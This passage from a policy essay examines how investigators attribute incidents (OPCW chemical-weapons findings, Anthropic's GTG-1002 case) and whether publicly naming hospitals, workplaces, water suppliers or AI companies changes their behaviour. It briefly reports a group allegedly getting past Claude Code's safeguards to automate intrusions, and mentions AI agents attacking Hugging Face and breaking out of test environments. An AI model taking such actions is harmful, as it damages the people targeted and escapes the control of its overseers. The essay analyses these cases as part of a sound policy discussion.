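The complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss. ScheerPost's *Highly protected OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons* (2026), which takes the dissenters' side, reports that the OPCW has admitted concealing both the advice of German toxicologists and that it had consulted them. If this is right, the omission was a fault even if the later toxicologist was correct, because it kept readers from weighing the two expert opinions.

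The attribution team also belonged to the organisation whose work the dissenters had criticised, although it consulted ten experts. A more independent check may now be possible because Syria's new authorities have given the OPCW more than 50,000 pages of documents, and inspectors have interviewed former weapons experts. Investigators can compare the Douma report with any relevant government records in those documents.

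### Salisbury and the unnamed chemical

In March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain said the poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia. At Britain's request, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took its own samples and sent them to independent laboratories.

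In its public summary, released in April, the OPCW confirmed Britain's findings about the identity of the chemical without naming it or saying where it came from. Member states received the full report, which included the chemical's name and structure. Anyone who knew what Britain had said could work out that the OPCW meant a Novichok. There was a clear reason to leave the structure out of the summary, since it could have helped someone make the poison. The summary did not confirm Britain's claim that Russia was responsible.

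Giving the details only to governments created a different problem. Two days after the summary appeared, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report that mentioned BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people but does not usually kill them. He suggested that BZ had poisoned the Skripals. A few days later, the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to check the laboratories' work.

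Member states had the full report, but the public had to choose between Lavrov's quotation and the OPCW's explanation. Any party that holds a confidential report can quote a misleading part of it. A publisher that shares a confidential version widely should be ready to release enough context to answer a misleading quotation.

### Anthropic's accusation against a Chinese group

When someone misuses an AI system, the company that made it is often the first to investigate. In November 2025 Anthropic attributed an espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The entry in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* reports that the group allegedly got past the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The group then used the agent to automate 80 to 90 per cent of its intrusions against roughly 30 targets. Anthropic detected and blocked the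 activity.

This account combines a claim about what happened with a claim about who was responsible. Anthropic can see the instructions its customers send and how Claude Code responds, so it is well placed to show that someone used the product in this way. Those records are weaker evidence that the Chinese state was involved. An investigator might consider the attackers' language, working hours, servers and choice of targets, but a skilled attacker can fake some of these or work through someone else's account.

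The database entry is inconsistent about how certain the link to China is. Its summary describes a "purported Chinese state-linked group", but its title drops "purported" and calls the attacker a "Chinese State-Linked Operator". Its list of deployers includes an "Unknown Chinese state-sponsored entity". A state-linked group might be a private contractor that sometimes works for the government, whereas sponsorship implies that the government supported the group. A reader who saw only the list of deployers would miss the doubt expressed in the summary.

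Anthropic made the tool, investigated the attack and published the accusation. Its account, in which an alert company stops the misuse of a very capable product, can also help its reputation. This does not show that the account is false, but it makes an outside check more valuable.

The database links 34 reports to the incident, but they could all repeat one announcement. Better corroboration would come from a target that had recorded the same intrusion, or a government that had traced the group by other means. The database's summary mentions neither, though such evidence may still exist. It describes those harmed only in general terms, such as "Entities targeted by GTG-1002", so readers do not know whom to ask.

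### What a credible attribution needs

The Syrian cases suggest five conditions for a credible attribution. The table shows how the OPCW tried to meet them in its Douma report and how an AI company could do something similar.

| Condition | The Douma attribution | A possible equivalent for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to say who was responsible | The member states' decision of June 2018 | Ask an outside body to investigate, with written authority to name the attacker |
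| Stated standard of proof | Reasonable grounds to believe | Give separate levels of confidence for the event, the attacker and any state sponsor |
| Chain of custody | Recorded handling of samples and files | Preserve the logs at once and give an outsider a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes |
| Right of reply | Requests to Syria and Russia for evidence | Show the accused the main allegations and publish any answer |
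| Someone else able to check | Outside laboratories, and records kept for use by courts | Share the full evidence with a government or evaluator bound to secrecy |

An investigator's mandate matters even when the evidence is good, because an accused party may attack the investigator's authority instead of answering the evidence, as Russia did. A right of reply lets the accused party try to change the result but does not let it prevent publication. Syria's refusal to answer did not stop the report, and the team did not treat the refusal as proof of guilt.

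An AI company may have reasons to skip a step. It might not warn a suspected spy before publication, for instance, because the warning could help the spy destroy evidence. In that case, the company could warn the likely victims first and leave out the attacker's name until someone else had checked the attribution.

### The cost of a wrong name

Whether sarin was used in an attack doesn't depend on who fired the rockets. A report can therefore be right about the attack but harm an innocent party by naming the wrong culprit. A wrongly accused state might face sanctions or air strikes, and a wrongly accused company might lose customers who don't return after a correction. Investigators may also stop looking for the real culprit.

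An investigator can weigh the risk of naming the wrong party against the benefit of naming the right one. Let p be the probability that the name is correct, B the benefit if it is, and H the harm if it is wrong. Naming does more good than harm, on average, when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p is greater than H/(B + H). If the harm would be four times the benefit, the investigator should be more than 80 per cent sure. If it would be nine times the benefit, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. The threshold falls if the danger is continuing and people need the name to protect themselves.

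In July 2026, Hugging Face had to decide whether to name a developer when it knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. If it had guessed wrong, the company it named might have had to disclose confidential logs to prove its innocence, and OpenAI would have had less reason to look at its own agents.

Not naming a culprit avoids a direct false accusation, but it can leave several innocent parties under suspicion, and others may name one on weaker evidence, as they did after Ghouta. An investigator can limit both problems by first publishing what happened and saying that responsibility is still undecided, then naming the culprit when the evidence is strong enough. The OPCW did this for Douma, though nearly four years passed between its two reports.

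## Does naming an organisation change what it does?

Publishing the right name achieves little unless that organisation or others like it change their behaviour. Researchers have measured how hospitals, employers and water suppliers responded after their failures became public. Most results show improvement, but publicity about heart surgery also led hospitals to avoid some of the sickest patients. There is much less evidence about AI developers.

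### Public and private reports on hospitals

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison, Wisconsin, that bought health care together, published a safety report on 24 local hospitals. The report compared each hospital's deaths and complications with the numbers expected for its patients, and listed the best performers first. The Madison newspaper carried it as an insert.

*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) used it to compare public findings with private ones. The researchers randomly divided Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals into two groups. Each hospital in one group received a private report on its own results, and the other group received no report. About nine months later, the researchers asked all the hospitals what they were doing to improve. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard,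 Stockard and Tusler, 2005) then checked the hospitals' results two years after the report.

The differences were clearest among hospitals with poor scores in maternity care, which many blamed on heavy bleeding after delivery.

| Hospitals with poor maternity scores | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working to reduce bleeding after nine months | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Still worse than expected after two years | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

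Hospitals with private reports knew as much about their own maternity results as those in the public report, but were far less likely to act on them. Some hospitals will have improved only because they had been unlucky the first time, but this should have happened in all three groups.

The advantage of publicity was less clear across all the hospitals. When the researchers compared average changes and adjusted for hospital size, the public and private groups improved by about the same amount. The public group did significantly better only when the researchers left out one large hospital whose rating had fallen. The 24 hospitals were also assigned to the public group by location, not at random, and earlier dealings with the Alliance may have made them more responsive.

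Patients did not abandon the hospitals with poor ratings. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no significant change in market share. Most doctors in the area worked with only one hospital, so switching hospitals would usually have meant changing doctors too. But people remembered the report. Before publication, 40 per cent of those surveyed could correctly name a lower-rated hospital. Soon afterwards, 63 per cent of those who had seen or heard about the report could do so. The researchers concluded that hospitals probably improved to protect their reputations.

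Publicity also caused resentment. On a scale from 1 to 5, staff at hospitals in the public report rated its validity at 2.1 on average, compared with 2.6 at hospitals with private reports. Some hospitals also expected better scores without better care. When asked how their scores would improve, 15 per cent mentioned only changes in how they coded patients' records.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

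In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in much of the United States, standardised its policy on press releases. Its regional offices would normally issue one when an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA's director called this "regulation by shaming".

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied how OSHA's press releases about fines affected other workplaces. OSHA was much more likely to issue a release when a fine was above a certain cutoff. A factory fined $41,000, just above the cutoff, probably resembles one fined $39,000, just below it, so Johnson could compare what inspectors later found at the neighbours of each. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so managers had little chance to negotiate a fine just below it, and Johnson found no sign that fines clustered there.

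Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* reports that OSHA did not follow its own rule consistently, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Later inspections of workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres found 0.45 fewer violations on average. The draft calculates that if the extra press releases caused the whole difference, each one led to about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection (0.45 divided by 0.26), a 73 per cent reduction from the comparison workplaces' average of 2.36.

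The effect shrank with distance, to about 36 per cent within 10 kilometres and 30 per cent within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Businesses in other sectors did not respond. Serious accidents also became rarer. In the draft, neighbours of workplaces with fines just above the cutoff had 47 per cent fewer inspections triggered by a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers. Employers could not easily produce that drop by tidying up for inspectors.

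Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. An earlier draft put the figure at 40 or more, but counted only inspected workplaces within 5 kilometres. The estimate depends heavily on how many neighbouring workplaces are close enough to notice the press release, so it cannot apply directly to an industry with five or six companies.

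An anonymous press release might have had some effect if managers were just learning that OSHA was issuing large fines. Johnson offers two pieces of evidence against this explanation. Neighbours did not concentrate on the kinds of violation that the press release described. The named workplaces also seemed to improve more than others with similar fines, although both groups had already experienced OSHA's enforcement first-hand. This second result comes from a small sample, and Johnson treats it as only suggestive.

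He thinks employers wanted to avoid trouble with their workers. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that workplaces improved in areas with strong unions but not where unions were weak. Business customers can also react. Starbucks stopped buying from a maker of flavourings a week after OSHA publicised violations there, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Publicity may therefore have little effect unless a reader can penalise the company.

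### Telling customers about their water

Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to produce an annual report for customers that lists any violations of drinking water standards. Suppliers already had to report violations to their state, so the new rule mainly changed what customers knew. California would make a similar change if it published the AI incident reports it now keeps confidential.

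Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail them the report, while smaller ones only had to make it available. The paper estimates that mailing reduced violations by 30 to 44 per cent. Their *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* adds that large suppliers had previously committed about one violation every two years, and that the reduction would bring this to about one every three or three and a half years.

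*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) found a similar effect in a national study of 46,900 suppliers. It compared comparable suppliers above and below the size limits at which stricter publicity rules began. Disclosure reduced health-related violations by about 33 per cent, and the improvement lasted for at least four years. There was weaker evidence that mailing the report or putting it online had any additional effect.

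Customers could do little with the information, because nearly every supplier had a local monopoly. Even a household that switched to bottled water for drinking would still buy tap water for washing. In the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead thought suppliers might have feared political pressure. But the national study found no difference by customers' income or politics, and the researchers now think it more likely that suppliers learned how to prevent violations. If they are right, a duty to report can help even when readers have no power over the company. It would also weaken the case for naming, because a company might learn just as much from preparing a confidential report.

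Suppliers could also avoid a violation by taking more samples instead of cleaning the water. Suppose a rule allows bacteria in no more than 5 per cent of samples. A supplier that finds them in 3 of 50 samples is over the limit, but if 10 more samples are all clean, its rate falls to exactly 5 per cent. *Sampling out* found evidence of this behaviour in Massachusetts. It calculated that suppliers would have had significantly more violations if they had taken only the number of samples the law required.

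### Surgeons who avoid the sickest patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied the effects in *Is More Information Better?*, using national data on mostly elderly Medicare patients. They found that the reports helped match patients to suitable hospitals, but also encouraged doctors and hospitals to choose their patients more carefully. Severely ill patients received fewer bypass operations and more treatments that were less effective but did not count in the published results. Overall, the study found that costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest.

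Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 2 per cent risk of death and 10 with a 20 per cent risk. Her expected death rate is 3.8 per cent. If she turns away the 10 sickest, it falls to 2 per cent, although she has not become a better surgeon. The states adjusted their figures for patients' health, which reduces the benefit of turning people away, but a surgeon may still be tempted to do so when she notices risks that the adjustment misses.

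Dranove and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run, and publicity may have had other benefits later. Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found in *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* that surgeons in Pennsylvania with poor ratings performed fewer operations. If their patients went to better surgeons, some of those patients probably benefited.

It may be hard to get the benefits of naming organisations without also encouraging them to game their scores. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post that reviews several studies, argues that providers both improve quality and select patients strategically only when report cards are public. An AI company could similarly improve its safety score without changing its models, by refusing difficult evaluations or releasing its riskiest model only to customers who are unlikely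 to publish failures.

### Does exposure discourage voluntary reporting?

The organisations in these studies could not keep their results secret by declining to take part. The Alliance used state records of hospital stays, OSHA chose which workplaces to inspect, and the law required water suppliers to report. The findings therefore apply better to compulsory AI incident reports and audits than to evaluations that need the company's permission.

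In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Pressure and leniency can therefore work together to encourage self-reporting, but the study does not show what effect offering anonymity would have had.

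If companies acted on 88 per cent of public findings and 27 per cent of private ones, as the Wisconsin hospitals with poor maternity scores did, confidentiality would have to bring in about 3.3 times as many reports to lead to more repairs than naming companies would. Denmark's reform for air traffic controllers increased reports by far more than that, but confidentiality was only one part of the reform, which protected workers, not companies. No comparable figure exists for AI developers.

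### What happened when audits named AI companies

The best direct evidence on AI products is seven years old and concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The 2018 audit *Gender Shades* named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and showed that their products misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test.

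Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women that were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. The researchers also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group.

This suggests that the audit prompted repairs, but the comparison is weaker than Johnson's. The first audit did not include Amazon's and Kairos's products, so they might have improved over the same period too. The researchers had also shared the results with the three companies before publication, so some of the repairs might have happened without publicity. And because the second test used the same photographs as the first, a company could have tuned its product to them.

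The fault was also easier to measure and correct than many failures of frontier models. A company can collect more varied photographs, retrain its software and count the mistakes again. Nobody has an equally dependable way to stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test environment, and a company could run thousands of new tests without finding out what would cause an attempt.

More recent evidence from safety and transparency scorecards is hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C for safety in December 2024 and a C+ in July 2025. The institute changed its list of indicators between the two grades, and there was no comparison group of ungraded companies. The slightly higher grade therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the grades influenced Anthropic.

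The Stanford group that counted incident reports also publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores named companies on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, when the researchers used the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit the information themselves. Some companies disclosed facts they had not published before, so the index did make them more open. In 2025 the average fell to about 40, but the researchers had changed both the indicators and the group of companies. The scores don't measure whether the companies' models became safer.

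In 2026, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records, a parallel with Johnson's neighbouring workplaces. But Google still kept quiet about Gemini's breaches, and two companies' choices can't show the average effect of publicity. No published study appears to compare how frontier developers respond to named and unnamed findings.

### How far the results apply to frontier developers

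The effect of naming an organisation depends on what it can change, who can put pressure on it and how easily it can improve its results without becoming safer.

| Organisation | What it could change | Who could react | How it could game the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin hospitals | Care during and after childbirth | Residents, donors and doctors | Code patients' records differently |
| Workplaces near an OSHA press release | Equipment and working practices | Workers, unions and business customers | With difficulty, since OSHA's inspectors counted the violations |
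| Water suppliers | Treatment and monitoring | Residents, though few could switch | Take extra samples |
| Heart surgery providers | Quality of surgery and choice of patients | Patients and the doctors who refer them | Avoid very sick patients |
| Face analysis companies | Training data and software | Business customers and the press | Tune the software to the test |
| Frontier developers | Safeguards, monitoring and release dates | Business customers, investors, staff and regulators | Run fewer tests or define incidents narrowly |

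Publicity can change what a company does even when it has few competitors. The water suppliers improved although they had no competitors, and the hospitals improved without having lost patients. Frontier developers have more reason than either to worry about losing customers, because a business that buys access to one model can often switch to another. But switching helps only if the other model is safer, and AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every model it tested. A bank that reads about one company's failure may therefore reasonably keep using that company's model.

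A large customer could react more effectively than thousands of individual users. Like Starbucks, it could stop buying from a supplier, or it could demand a fix before renewing its contract. Investors are harder to predict, since they may punish a company for an expensive lawsuit but reward it for the rapid progress that alarms its evaluators. Skilled employees may have the kind of bargaining power that unions gave workers in Johnson's study, because they would be hard to replace.

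Regulators may matter most, since they can act even if every customer stays. But a regulator that already receives the company's name in confidence does not need the name published to act. Publishing it then adds pressure mainly by letting legislators and journalists ask why the regulator has done nothing.

The Wisconsin researchers thought publicity worked there because the report circulated widely, the hospitals expected another, and readers could easily tell the best from the worst. News about frontier developers already circulates widely. The other two conditions are harder to meet while evaluations remain irregular and companies' results are not comparable. Naming a company once, deep in a long document, might have much less effect than publishing a short table every six months.

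The surgery study suggests that the table should not be too simple. Scoring companies on the number of incidents they report would reward poor monitoring, so an evaluator could instead score whether a company looked for incidents, reported them on time and fixed the causes. An outside check of a random sample of the company's records, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, would make cheating riskier.

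There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Wisconsin experiment by assigning companies to groups, but researchers could assign findings instead. Suppose an evaluator has found 40 minor weaknesses across several companies. It could publish 20, chosen at random, with the company's name and the other 20 without it, then check after six months how many of each the companies had fixed. A company that feared being named in the next round might also fix the weaknesses published without its name, so the experiment could underestimate the effect of naming.
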